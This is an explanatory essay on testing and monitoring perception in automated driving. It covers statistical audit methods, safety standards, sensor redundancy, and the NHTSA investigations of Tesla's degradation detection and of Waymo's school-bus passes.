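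A test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a detector, all with a true miss rate of 5%, and tests each on the same 2,000 pedestrians. The luckiest version may appear to miss only about 4.1%. If the team picks that version and reports that figure, it understates the true miss rate, even though the test was sound for each version separately. The bias is smaller when the versions tend to miss the same pedestrians, because their measured miss rates then vary together. Searching one test set for weak slices creates a similar problem, since some slices will look weak only by chance.

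If a team keeps repairing errors and rerunning the same test, the detector eventually finds every pedestrian in the set. The rule of three no longer applies to that result, because the team has effectively trained on the test. The team can instead record new verification data after using the old set a few times. It should also log every use, because a good result is weaker evidence after many attempts.

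### Looking for failures on purpose

A random sample of driving consists mostly of easy scenes. *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, August 2026) proposes using a limited inspection budget on dangerous scenes instead, an approach it calls Risk-Informed Slice Coverage (RISC). Hüger, who works for the car software company CARIAD, tried it on 1,000 street images from the Zenseact Open Dataset.

In the method's first step, a language model, here GPT-5.5 Thinking, lists conditions that could make a detector miss pedestrians. Hüger reviewed the list and kept six conditions that simple signals could identify. For example, a dark image counts as night, and a detected person close to a detected vehicle counts as possible occlusion. Hüger dropped a seventh condition, people at pedestrian crossings, because no simple signal identified it reliably.

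Each condition i receives a weight based on four judgements:

wᵢ ∝ severity × exposure × (1 / detectability) × overreliance

Overreliance is the risk that good average results lead people to trust the system too much. An image's risk score is the sum of the weights of its conditions, and an optional term can add signs of uncertainty. The 200 images with the highest scores form the audit set. Hüger compared it with 200 random images and 200 chosen by a simple manual rule:

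| Condition | Weight | Share of all 1,000 images | Random 200 | Manual rule | Risk-ranked 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible occlusion by a vehicle | 0.23 | 12.2% | 15.0% | 12.0% | 61.0% |
| Night or low light | 0.19 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Small or distant pedestrian | 0.15 | 24.9% | 23.5% | 23.0% | 83.0% |
| Glare | 0.11 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Crowd | 0.08 | 2.6% | 2.0% | 3.5% | 12.5% |
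| Blur | 0.05 | 10.0% | 9.5% | 11.5% | 10.5% |

The main measure is the share of audited images that meet at least one risk condition and contain at least one missed pedestrian. It was 34.0% for the random images, 35.0% for those chosen by the manual rule and 98.5% for the risk-ranked ones. When each of these images was weighted by its risk score, the result was 7.56% for the random images and 27.81% for the risk-ranked ones.

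Much of this difference follows from the definition. Of the 1,000 images, 634 met none of the conditions, so they couldn't count even if the detector missed something in them. A random audit could therefore score at most about 37% on average, while every image in the risk-ranked audit was eligible. The random audit came close to that maximum, so roughly nine in ten of the eligible images must have contained a miss. Drawing 200 of the 366 eligible images at random would probably have scored more than 90%, so the weights contributed little in this trial.

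Misses were so common because the detector was very weak. Hüger used the smallest version of YOLOv8 and shrank the images to an input size of 640 pixels. The detector missed 95.5% of the labelled pedestrians in the random images and 87.3% in the risk-ranked images. Hüger explains that the second figure is lower because the risk-ranked selection contained more images in which the detector had found at least one person, so it doesn't mean that these scenes were easier.

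The selection has a gap because the tags for occlusion, small pedestrians and crowds come from the detector's own predictions. If the detector misses the only pedestrian in an image, the image can't receive any of these tags, so it goes into the audit only if it is dark, blurred or full of glare. Tags from a different detector, or from lidar, would reduce this problem.

The ranking also can't add scenes that nobody recorded. The pool contained two night images, and the audit included both. Even if the detector had made no mistake in either, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate at night would be 78%. The audit included none of the three glare images.

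RISC therefore requires a report to state which conditions have too little evidence. For this trial, the report would give the results for occlusion and small pedestrians, and add that they support no conclusion about night driving. This coverage statement may be the most useful part of the method, because a single miss rate doesn't show that a condition is almost absent. However, it covers only conditions on the list. Pedestrian crossings dropped out of the list, so the coverage table doesn't show how many the pool contained.

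### From a search back to a rate

The 98.5% does not measure how often the detector fails on the road, and Hüger warns against reading it that way. A search targets conditions where failures are likely, so its success rate depends on which conditions it covers. Littlewood and Strigini make the same distinction for software in general, treating stress testing mainly as an aid to debugging and much less as a way to measure reliability.

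Weighting can restore an estimate if every image had a known chance of selection above zero. Suppose a pool has 10,000 independent images, 1,000 of them tagged as risky. The detector fails on 20% of the risky images and 2% of the others, so its true failure rate is 3.8%. The team can afford to check 400 images:

| Selection | Failures found, on average | Unweighted rate | Weighted rate | Standard error |
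|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 at random | 15 | 3.8% | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| 200 random risky ones, 200 random others | 44 | 11% | 3.8% | 0.9% |
| 300 random risky ones, 100 random others | 62 | 15.5% | 3.8% | 1.3% |
| 400 random risky ones | 80 | 20% | none | none |

The weighted rate multiplies each group's failure rate by its share of the pool and adds the results. In the second row, this is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2%. The team finds about three times as many failures as with a random sample and estimates the overall rate slightly more precisely. In the third row, it finds more failures but estimates the rate less precisely, because only 100 images represent 90% of the pool. In the last row, the team knows nothing about the other 9,000 images, and weighting cannot supply that information.

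RISC's ranking belongs with the last row because it always selects the top 200 images, leaving the other 800 no chance of selection. A team that wants both to find many failures and to estimate the failure rate could take half its images from the top of the ranking and draw the other half at random from the rest. Hüger also suggests combining the ranking with random controls and quotas for each condition.

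Wrong tags, such as daytime images tagged as night, make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, because the weights depend only on how the team selected the images. However, the estimate applies only to the pool the images came from. To estimate reliability on the road, the team also needs to know how often each condition occurs in use and to have enough examples of each.

### The place of test results in a safety case

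ISO 21448, the standard that covers poor performance without a malfunction, divides driving scenarios by whether the developers know them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Improve the system or restrict its use, then test again | Confirm by testing |
| Unknown | Search for them, and estimate how much risk remains | No direct action |

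Labelled tests mainly cover the known scenarios in the top row. A team that knows about pedestrians behind parked cars can collect such scenes, measure the miss rate and decide whether it is low enough. Slice discovery moves unknown scenarios from the bottom row to the top, but only those present in the data. For the rest, developers following the standard explore more widely, including through long drives in real traffic, and set a limit for the remaining risk and a target for the testing that supports it. By the rule of three, a limit of one hazardous event per 100,000 hours requires 300,000 hours of driving without one.

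A method that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's roughly estimates the chance that the next surprising event will be of a kind not yet seen. If a team has logged 2,000 surprising events and 40 of them are the only one of their kind, that chance is about 40 / 2,000, or 2%. The method doesn't estimate how dangerous the new kinds of event are.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the road-vehicle standards to AI components. Developers who follow it turn the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the model and its data, test the model against them, and continue monitoring it in service. A miss rate therefore needs evidence about the data used to measure it, such as where the images came from, which conditions they cover and how accurate the labels are.

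UL 4600, first published in 2020 for vehicles that drive without human supervision, requires a complete safety case but sets no fixed miss rate or mileage. Developers must address each hazard and common mistake it lists, or explain why it doesn't apply. The standard also requires indicators that show during operation whether the assumptions in the case still hold. If a case assumes that the detector loses a nearby pedestrian for more than half a second in at most one encounter in 1,000, the developers have to keep measuring that rate on recordings from the fleet.

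Before releasing a software version, Waymo similarly uses its safety case to decide whether the version is safe enough. It later checks that decision against the crash statistics.

The SMIRK safety case, which Borg and colleagues published openly, is small enough to follow from end to end. It starts from the hazards, a missed pedestrian and needless braking, and derives requirements for the whole braking system, then for the network, such as the 7% limit on misses, and then for the data. The test on the verification data supports the claim that the network meets its requirements. The monitor that rejects unfamiliar images supports the separate claim that the network's output reaches the brakes only under conditions similar to those in the tests.

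A critic can challenge each step in the argument separately, for example by accepting the measured miss rate but doubting that 7% is low enough, or that the monitor recognises every unfamiliar image. A simulator makes the statistical part easier because the team can easily generate thousands of separate encounters with exact labels. But the simulated pedestrians come from a limited set of models and movements, so the sample represents encounters in the simulator rather than on real roads.

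## Can a fail-safe design make up for the errors that remain?

No test can show that a perception model's miss rate is zero, so designers have to assume the model will miss some pedestrians on the road. To be fail-safe despite these errors, the system must detect that perception has failed, warn the driver or hand over control, and bring the vehicle to a safe state.

### When stopping is safe

A stationary train is usually safe because signals keep other trains off its section of track. Train brakes are therefore designed to come on if they lose air pressure. Air in a pipe along the train holds them off, so a burst pipe stops the train. One exception is a burning train, which should leave a tunnel before it stops.

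An aircraft can't stop in the air, so its essential systems must keep working after a fault. Engineers call this fail-operational design, and it usually relies on duplicate parts. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals probably blocked the speed probes of an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic, according to the French accident investigators' final report (2012). The aircraft had three probes, but the same ice could reach all of them. The computers detected that the measured speeds disagreed and switched off the autopilot, but leaving the crew to fly by hand did not lead to a safe state. The aircraft stalled and hit the sea less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

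A car that stops in a fast lane of a motorway becomes a hazard. Handing control to the driver also takes time. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car starts to stop by itself. At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking at 4 m/s². It therefore needs some working perception for more than half a kilometre to stay in its lane and avoid the vehicle ahead.

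A car can also slow down when its detection range shrinks, but only if it detects the change. With the half-second delay and 7 m/s² braking from the earlier stopping example, a car that can detect obstacles at 100 metres can stop for a stationary one from about 123 km/h. If fog cuts the range to 40 metres, the limit is about 73 km/h.

### Detecting a miss without labels

On the road there are no labels, so a runtime monitor has to infer a miss from other signs:

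| Sign | What it can reveal | A miss without this sign |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | A doubtful box | A pedestrian with no box at all |
| Unfamiliar input | A scene unlike the training data | A pedestrian in dark clothing on an ordinary street |
| Poor image quality | Fog, glare or a dirty lens | A half-hidden pedestrian in a sharp image |
| Disagreement between sensors | An object that only one sensor finds | An object that both sensors miss |
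| Sudden disappearance | An object that vanishes between images | An object the detector never found |

Some misses give none of these signs. For example, a detector may treat a pedestrian as part of a hedge in good light on a familiar kind of road. Engineers sometimes call this a confident miss, although the detector produces no confidence score for the missed pedestrian.

At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the boxes that F2DNet discarded covered about four in five of the pedestrians it missed. A monitor could slow the car whenever a discarded box appears in its path. But it would also slow the car for many false detections, and it would still miss about a fifth of the pedestrians that F2DNet missed.

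### What a monitor leaves over

The rate of dangerous errors depends on how often the model and the monitor fail together:

rate of unnoticed misses = miss rate × share of misses on which the monitor is silent

If a model misses one object in 1,000, a monitor that catches 99% of the misses leaves one unnoticed miss per 100,000 objects, while a monitor that catches 60% leaves 40.

The two monitors could score equally well in a test that counts alarms on foggy images. Suppose 60% of the model's misses occur in fog or glare and 40% in clear images. A monitor that checks only image quality might raise the alarm for 99% of the misses in fog or glare and none of those in clear images, so it would catch about 59% of all misses. The useful measure is the share of real misses for which the alarm leaves enough time to respond.

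False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. Among a million objects, the model above misses 1,000, and a monitor that fails to flag 40% of those misses raises 600 correct alarms. If it also raises a false alarm for 1% of the objects the model detected, there are 9,990 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 18 is correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% makes about three in eight alarms correct, but a stricter alarm threshold usually makes the monitor miss more of the model's errors.

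The false-alarm rate per image has to be much lower still. A monitor that checks ten images a second and wrongly flags one in 100,000 raises a false alarm about every 2.8 hours. That may be tolerable if the car only slows a little, but not if it stops on a motorway. Drivers who get many needless warnings may also stop reacting to them.

### Two sensors with a shared weakness

A second sensor can act as a monitor for the first, or the car can simply respond to any object that either one reports. If each misses one object in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both miss the same object once in a million. Reliability engineers describe the effect of shared causes with a number β, the share of a sensor's failures that strike the other sensor too:

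joint miss rate = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Here p is the miss rate of each sensor. The table uses p = 0.001 and assumes that a shared cause affects every sensor in the car:

| Share of misses with a common cause | Two sensors | Three sensors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |

If all the sensors share a tenth of their misses, adding a second sensor reduces misses by a factor of ten, instead of the 1,000 expected if they failed independently, and adding a third makes almost no difference. Causes of shared misses include dense fog, which affects both cameras and lidar, a shared power supply, and training labels that omit the same kinds of people. Radar passes through fog much better, so adding it to a camera removes fog as a shared cause, though radar may have trouble telling a stationary pedestrian from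 the background.

A car that brakes when either sensor detects an object also brakes for the false alarms of both. Requiring both sensors to agree makes false alarms rarer, but the car then fails to brake for nearly two objects in 1,000, about twice as many as with one sensor. Disagreement alone doesn't show which sensor is right, so the safest response is often to slow down, which gives both sensors more time.

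Developers have a strong reason to hope that sensors fail independently, because they would then need far less test data. To show directly that two sensors fail together at most once in a million objects, a team would need three million independent objects without a joint miss. If it could assume independence, it would need only about 3,000 objects without a miss for each sensor. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, examined whether this assumption holds for image-recognition networks. The networks' errors were correlated even when the researchers trained them separately on different data or used a training objective that rewarded independence. Giving each network a different view of the same three-dimensional digit reduced the correlation more, but not enough to allow the full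 cut in test data. The experiment shows that separate training doesn't guarantee independence, but it doesn't establish how large β is in a car, because handwritten digits are far simpler than streets.

### Counting joint failures

A team can measure β directly from labelled recordings. It records both sensors at once, runs both detectors, and sorts every labelled object by whether both detectors, only one, or neither found it. The labels must come from an independent source, or they may miss the same objects the detectors miss.

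Such a test can expose a shared weakness with much less data than it takes to rule one out. Suppose two sensors each miss one object in 1,000. If their misses are independent, there is a 3% chance that both will miss the same object at least once in 30,000 independent objects. If a tenth of their misses have a common cause, that chance is about 95%. A single joint miss is good evidence against independence. If there were none, the rule of three would only put an upper limit of about one in 10,000 on the joint miss rate.

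Estimating β takes longer. Among 30,000 objects, the first sensor misses about 30. If the second sensor misses three of those, the estimate of β is 10%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 27%. With ten times as many objects and 30 joint misses out of 300, the interval narrows to about 7% to 14%.

The same calculation applies to a monitor. To show that it flags at least 99% of the detector's misses, a team needs about 300 independent misses, and the monitor must flag all of them. If the detector misses one object in 1,000, this takes about 300,000 labelled objects. Collecting misses from difficult scenes is faster, but the result may not apply to misses in ordinary scenes. The team cannot use a weaker detector to get more misses either, because it will also miss easy objects that the real one would find.

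### From overlooked hazards to accidents

An unnoticed miss may not cause an accident, because the detector may find the object a moment later. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) quantify this risk in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* with a model of a car that moves at random between eight situations. These combine fast or slow driving, an intersection or the road between intersections, and the presence or absence of a hazard that requires braking. The researchers used recordings of human drivers to estimate how often the situation changes. When a hazard appears, the car detects it on time, detects it late or overlooks it. They use the model to calculate the probability of an accident over thousands of hours.

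In one set of runs, the car responded perfectly to every hazard it detected on time. When it overlooked one hazard in 1,000 at first, the probability of a serious accident reached about 0.1% after 9,100 hours. With one in 10,000, the probability was about ten times lower. Popov and colleagues call even these miss rates very optimistic. At high speed, overlooking hazards between intersections raised the risk more than overlooking them at intersections. The reverse was true at low speed. A developer with a limited budget would therefore start by reducing misses in fast driving between intersections.

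These accident probabilities are low partly because the model counts any need to brake at 2 m/s² or more as a hazard. A car driving fast between intersections meets about 170 such hazards per hour. If it drove like this for only 1,000 of the 9,100 hours and overlooked one hazard in 1,000, it would overlook about 170. Nearly all overlooked hazards must therefore end harmlessly in the model. These runs also assume that the car always detects an overlooked hazard eventually, after 0.8 seconds on average in fast driving between intersections, and that no accident can happen before then. They therefore exclude misses that last until impact, which are the worst case for any monitor.

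In other runs, the car had perfect perception but an imperfect driving policy, the part that decides how to respond, including its safety monitors. At the higher of two failure rates, 10⁻⁵, the probability of a serious accident after 9,100 hours was 1.2%, about twelve times the worst result for perception alone. In runs that combined both kinds of failure, overlooking one hazard in 100,000 instead of one in a million made almost no difference. Popov and colleagues conclude that safety depends mainly on the driving policy. That conclusion depends on the values they chose, since a failure rate over time and a probability per hazard aren't directly comparable. But the results support the narrower conclusion that once perception is very good, a small failure rate in the planner or the monitor can cancel the benefit of improving perception further.

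### Tesla's degradation detection

A US investigation of Tesla concerns a monitor that may have failed along with the perception system it was meant to check. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system steers, brakes and accelerates, but Tesla says drivers must stay attentive and intervene when necessary, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, which cites Reuters. In mid-2021, Tesla began replacing its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone. It also introduced software to detect when poor visibility degrades the cameras' performance.

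The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) on 17 October 2024 to assess whether FSD responded appropriately to reduced visibility. The evaluation covered about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that happened when fog, dust or a low sun, for example, made it hard to see the road. A pedestrian died in one of them.

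On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, including the fatal one. The agency is also analysing six more recent incidents that may be related. It now describes the problem as the degradation detection system failing to recognise a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

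According to NHTSA, in the crashes it has reviewed, the monitor did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions where the monitor detected nothing or alerted late. In each of those, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. If this account is right, the conditions that made FSD lose or miss the vehicle also made the monitor fail, or the monitor detected them too late to help.

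NHTSA made these observations during an open investigation. It writes that the data "raise concerns" and calls the problem an alleged defect. It has not found that the vehicles are defective or published a finding that a better alert would have prevented any of the crashes.

Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023. By Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it. This figure doesn't measure how often the monitor warns drivers in time, because the agency selected only cases that ended in a crash and so left out drives in which a warning prevented one.

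According to NHTSA, Tesla also stated publicly in April 2025 that a technique it calls "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation caused by glare. In March 2026, the agency still didn't know when Tesla had deployed the update to the monitor or which cars had it. NHTSA believes the crashes may have been under-reported, because Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying them uniformly.

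Little of Tesla's account is public in the company's own words. Tesla argued in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) that releasing the marked parts of its first response would help competitors. A later response is entirely confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

On 2 July 2026, the agency asked Tesla for evidence that would show how well the monitor works. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) covers two versions of the monitor, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, Tesla must provide the numbers of true and false positives and negatives, the alarm threshold, and the number of examples of fog, glare and dust in the training, validation and test data. Tesla must also state how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility and how much longer it takes to alert the driver.

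NHTSA also asks about the trade-off between missed warnings and false ones. It wants to know what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real problems. It also asks why, in 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A less noticeable alert may annoy fewer drivers but is easier to overlook. The agency also requests material on an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The document's contents aren't public, and what Tesla's engineers concluded can't be known from the title alone.

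The driver is the last safeguard in this design, but the low sun or dust that impairs the camera's view can also impair the driver's. According to the letter, drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle. The letter also asks Tesla whether public statements such as "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" match the system's capabilities.

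Tesla's answers to NHTSA's 24 questions were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of these to 23 September, including the questions on the crashes, photon counting, "Radar Saves Us" and the reduction of false alarms. The question about the monitor's true and false alarms kept its August deadline. So far, there appears to have been no recall, and the investigation appears to remain open.

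## Does repairing a diagnosed failure mode work in service?

Every failure mode that developers remove leaves fewer errors for monitors and drivers to catch. For a detector that misses pedestrians behind parked cars, a repair could go through these steps:

1. Write the failure mode as a rule that labellers can apply.
2. Collect and label recordings that fit the rule, or change the code if the fault lies there.
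3. Retrain the detector on the old and new images together.
4. Test it on fresh examples of the failure mode and on everything the old version could do.
5. Release it to a few cars, then to the rest.
6. Count how often the failure still occurs on the road.

The second step depends on the diagnosis. More images of hidden pedestrians help only if a lack of them caused the misses, which the team can check by retraining with and without them. If the detector already draws a box but gives it a low score, the team can lower the confidence threshold instead. This produces more false alarms, but it never turns a hit into a miss, which retraining can do, because the extra boxes are matched last.

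### Comparing two versions case by case

Suppose the old version missed 50 of 5,000 labelled pedestrians, all of them behind parked cars. The team retrains it and runs both versions on the same images:

| | New version finds | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old version found | 4,890 | 60 |
| Old version missed | 40 | 10 |

A test on the known failures alone would report that the new version fixes 40 out of 50. But it also misses 60 pedestrians whom the old version found, so the total rises from 50 to 70:

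change in miss rate = (new misses − fixed misses) / labelled pedestrians = (60 − 40) / 5,000 = +0.4 percentage points

In software engineering, a regression is a fault that an update introduces into something that worked before. Engineers look for regressions by rerunning old tests. For a detector, each labelled object can serve as a test. The evaluation program stores every label's status, so the team can join the two versions' results by label and list the 60 new misses. New false alarms are harder to list because they have no label to join on, so the program has to compare the positions of the two versions' boxes.

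A new version can also be more dangerous even though its miss rate is lower. If the new version here had created only 20 new misses, the miss rate would have fallen from 1.0% to 0.6%, and a team that looked only at this rate would probably have released it. But those 20 could all be people close to the car. The team can use the list of changed cases to check how far away they were and whether the cases share a condition.

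Some of these changes have nothing to do with the repair. The team picked the 50 pedestrians because the old version missed them, and a model retrained on the old data with a different random seed would detect some of them too. The team can measure this effect by training such a model as a control. If the control fixes 15 of the 50 misses and creates 15 new ones, the new images account for only about 25 of the 40 fixes and 45 of the 60 new misses. Using several seeds would make the estimate more reliable.

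Chance also affects the balance between fixes and new misses. If the update made no difference on average, each of the 100 changed cases would be equally likely to be a fix or a new miss. A split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 would then occur about 6% of the time, assuming the cases are independent. So there is only moderate evidence that the new version is worse overall, although it did miss the 60 people on the list.

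### Negative flips

In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021), Yan, Xiong and colleagues at Amazon studied this problem in image classification. They call a case a negative flip if the old model got it right and the new one gets it wrong. When they replaced an 18-layer network with a 50-layer one on ImageNet, accuracy rose from about 70% to about 75%, yet about 4% of the images were negative flips. The larger network corrected a little over two errors for each new one it made. To reduce negative flips, they trained the new network to imitate the old one, especially on images the old one had classified correctly. This can lower accuracy somewhat because it limits how much the new network can differ from the old one.

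The 4% rate is for photographs in 1,000 classes and can't be applied to pedestrian detectors, but it does mean that a rule against all negative flips would block almost any update. A team could instead forbid new misses within the car's stopping distance and have people review the other flips. Flips near the confidence threshold need less attention, because a drop in a pedestrian's score from 0.51 to 0.49 is a small change. But the car still loses track of the pedestrian if the score stays below the threshold for many images in a row.

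### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop, and remain stopped, for a school bus that displays its stop signals. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars began driving on too early after stopping for such buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cause was a regression.

Waymo's cars had long included features to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The software release of 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. After that change, the system could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would drive on to get out of the way.

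The first event that Waymo traces to this behaviour happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and continued before the stop arm had retracted. On the same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around the front of it, close to students who were getting off. These may be the same event. The Atlanta incident led the regulator, NHTSA, to open an investigation on 17 October. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency knew of only this one incident but thought similar ones had probably occurred, because Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week.

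In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such passes and found the behaviour. On 30 October the company decided to release a fix outside its normal schedule, and installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

*Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter to Waymo of 20 November from the Austin Independent School District, whose buses carry cameras, lists 19 passes of school buses by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. Five came after 5 November, by which date Waymo had told the district that software updates were in place. In one of them, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. The five later passes don't prove that the fix failed, because the rollout had only begun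 on 5 November and the cars involved may still have been running the old software.

On 24 November, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*). By 1 December the district had counted a 20th citation, according to a CBS News report quoted in The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers*. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, for 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the new software, so the recall changed nothing in the cars. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions.

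The district also helped Waymo gather data in a joint session that covered various light patterns and conditions, according to a company statement in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The passes continued, and the district's count had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

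One of the January passes happened differently. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary facts from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate carmakers. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in clear weather and daylight, an empty Waymo car in Austin met a school bus on the other side of an undivided road. The bus was picking up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then asked a remote assistant, a person who advises the car from a distance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

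Four other vehicles had passed the bus before the assistant answered, and a fifth followed the Waymo car. Nobody crashed, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

### What a comparison with labels would have caught

A standard perception test for these scenes would compare the model's output with labels such as "school bus", "red lights flashing" and "stop arm extended". In both cases, the car may have passed much of that test:

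| Task | Autumn 2025, by Waymo's account | 12 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the bus | The car slowed or stopped for it | The car stopped for it |
| Recognise the active signals | The car was yielding to the bus | The car asked a person, who answered wrongly |
| Wait until the signals end | The car inferred that it was blocking a vehicle and drove on | The car drove on after the answer |

In the autumn cases, the fault was in inferring the intent of the bus or another vehicle. A car could have broken the law even if its detector had found every bus and stop arm, so training on more pictures of school buses in different light would not have corrected the fault.

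A regression test of the whole driving system could have exposed the problem. Engineers would rebuild recorded encounters with stopped school buses in a simulator and run both the old and new software through them. They would label each encounter with the time when the car may legally move, and any car that moved earlier would fail. The simulation must run long enough for the bus to load its passengers, because a test that ended when the car stopped would miss a car that drove off ten seconds later. It must also include traffic that could cause the software to classify its own car as being in the way.

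In January, a label check could have shown how often the system was unsure about signals that were plainly active. The system's question to the assistant suggests it had some doubt, but Waymo may also require a human answer in some situations whatever the car has recognised. A company can test the assistants in the same way, by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into the real questions and counting how often they wrongly answer "No". It could also require a second answer before the car moves, because a wrong "No" sends the car past children, while a wrong "Yes" only makes it wait a little longer.

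In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how it detects and classifies stopped school buses and what criteria the car and the remote assistants use to decide whether it may proceed. If a video doesn't explain the car's behaviour, Waymo must add views of the perception and planning that led to it. With such records for each incident, engineers could tell whether the system failed to recognise a bus or recognised it and passed anyway.

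### Counting passes after the fix

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall solved the problem. It covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three quarters of those Waymo owns (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*, 2026). Most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The total number of incidents is confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026). NHTSA will examine what caused the later incidents and whether the fix was adequate.

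These incidents show that cars with the fix still passed stopped buses, but the fix may have made such passes less frequent. The rollout ended only eight weeks after the first known event, and the period after it was much longer. If there had been 20 passes in those eight weeks and 30 in the next 36 weeks of school, most would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate had fallen by two thirds.

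Austin's school district counted 19 passes by 20 November, an average of 1.5 a week over the school year, and five more by mid-January. Allowing for holidays, those five fell in about five weeks of school. The old average would give seven or eight passes in that time, and five or fewer would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. If all 19 earlier passes happened after 22 September, the old rate was above two a week, and that probability falls to about 3%. This rough comparison suggests some improvement but doesn't establish it, and the number of Waymo cars near Austin's schools may also have changed.

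Atlanta's figures are harder to use because they begin before the August release. Its schools had recorded nine passes since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026), and some of those may have had another cause.

A better measure is the number of passes per encounter with a stopped school bus. NHTSA has asked Waymo how many such encounters each car has had and which software version was in use at each incident. For twelve days during the November rollout, some cars had the new software and others the old, which made a direct comparison possible. But if, for example, the old version passed two buses in every 1,000 encounters and the new one passed one, Waymo would need about 23,500 encounters with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

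Even a clear fall would not show which change caused it. The November release stopped the car from treating not blocking others as more important than waiting for the bus, but it also included other improvements to how the car behaves around school buses.

Waymo maintains that its repairs have worked. When it announced the recall, it said the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, and it refused to suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. In November 2026, it said it had made further significant improvements and had "received no citations since March", as quoted by Bot Mutiny.

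If this is right, it is stronger evidence of improvement than the winter figures. Even without the summer holidays, March to early November includes about 20 weeks of school, and Austin alone had recorded roughly one pass a week in the winter. But a pass leads to a citation only if someone records it and acts on it. In autumn 2025, Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault while the district counted 19 passes. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman expects many more passes where school buses carry no cameras. And if the cars did improve after March, later changes may be the reason, rather than the fix that the recall describes.

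Waymo handled another fault more cautiously. Its cars sometimes drove at speed into freeway construction zones because they prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The company restricted freeway driving until it could find and address the causes. Waymo reports that it began updating the software on 16 June 2026 and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. Such a restriction keeps cars away from the hazard while engineers work, even if the diagnosis is incomplete. The equivalent for school buses would have been the morning and afternoon pause that Austin requested.

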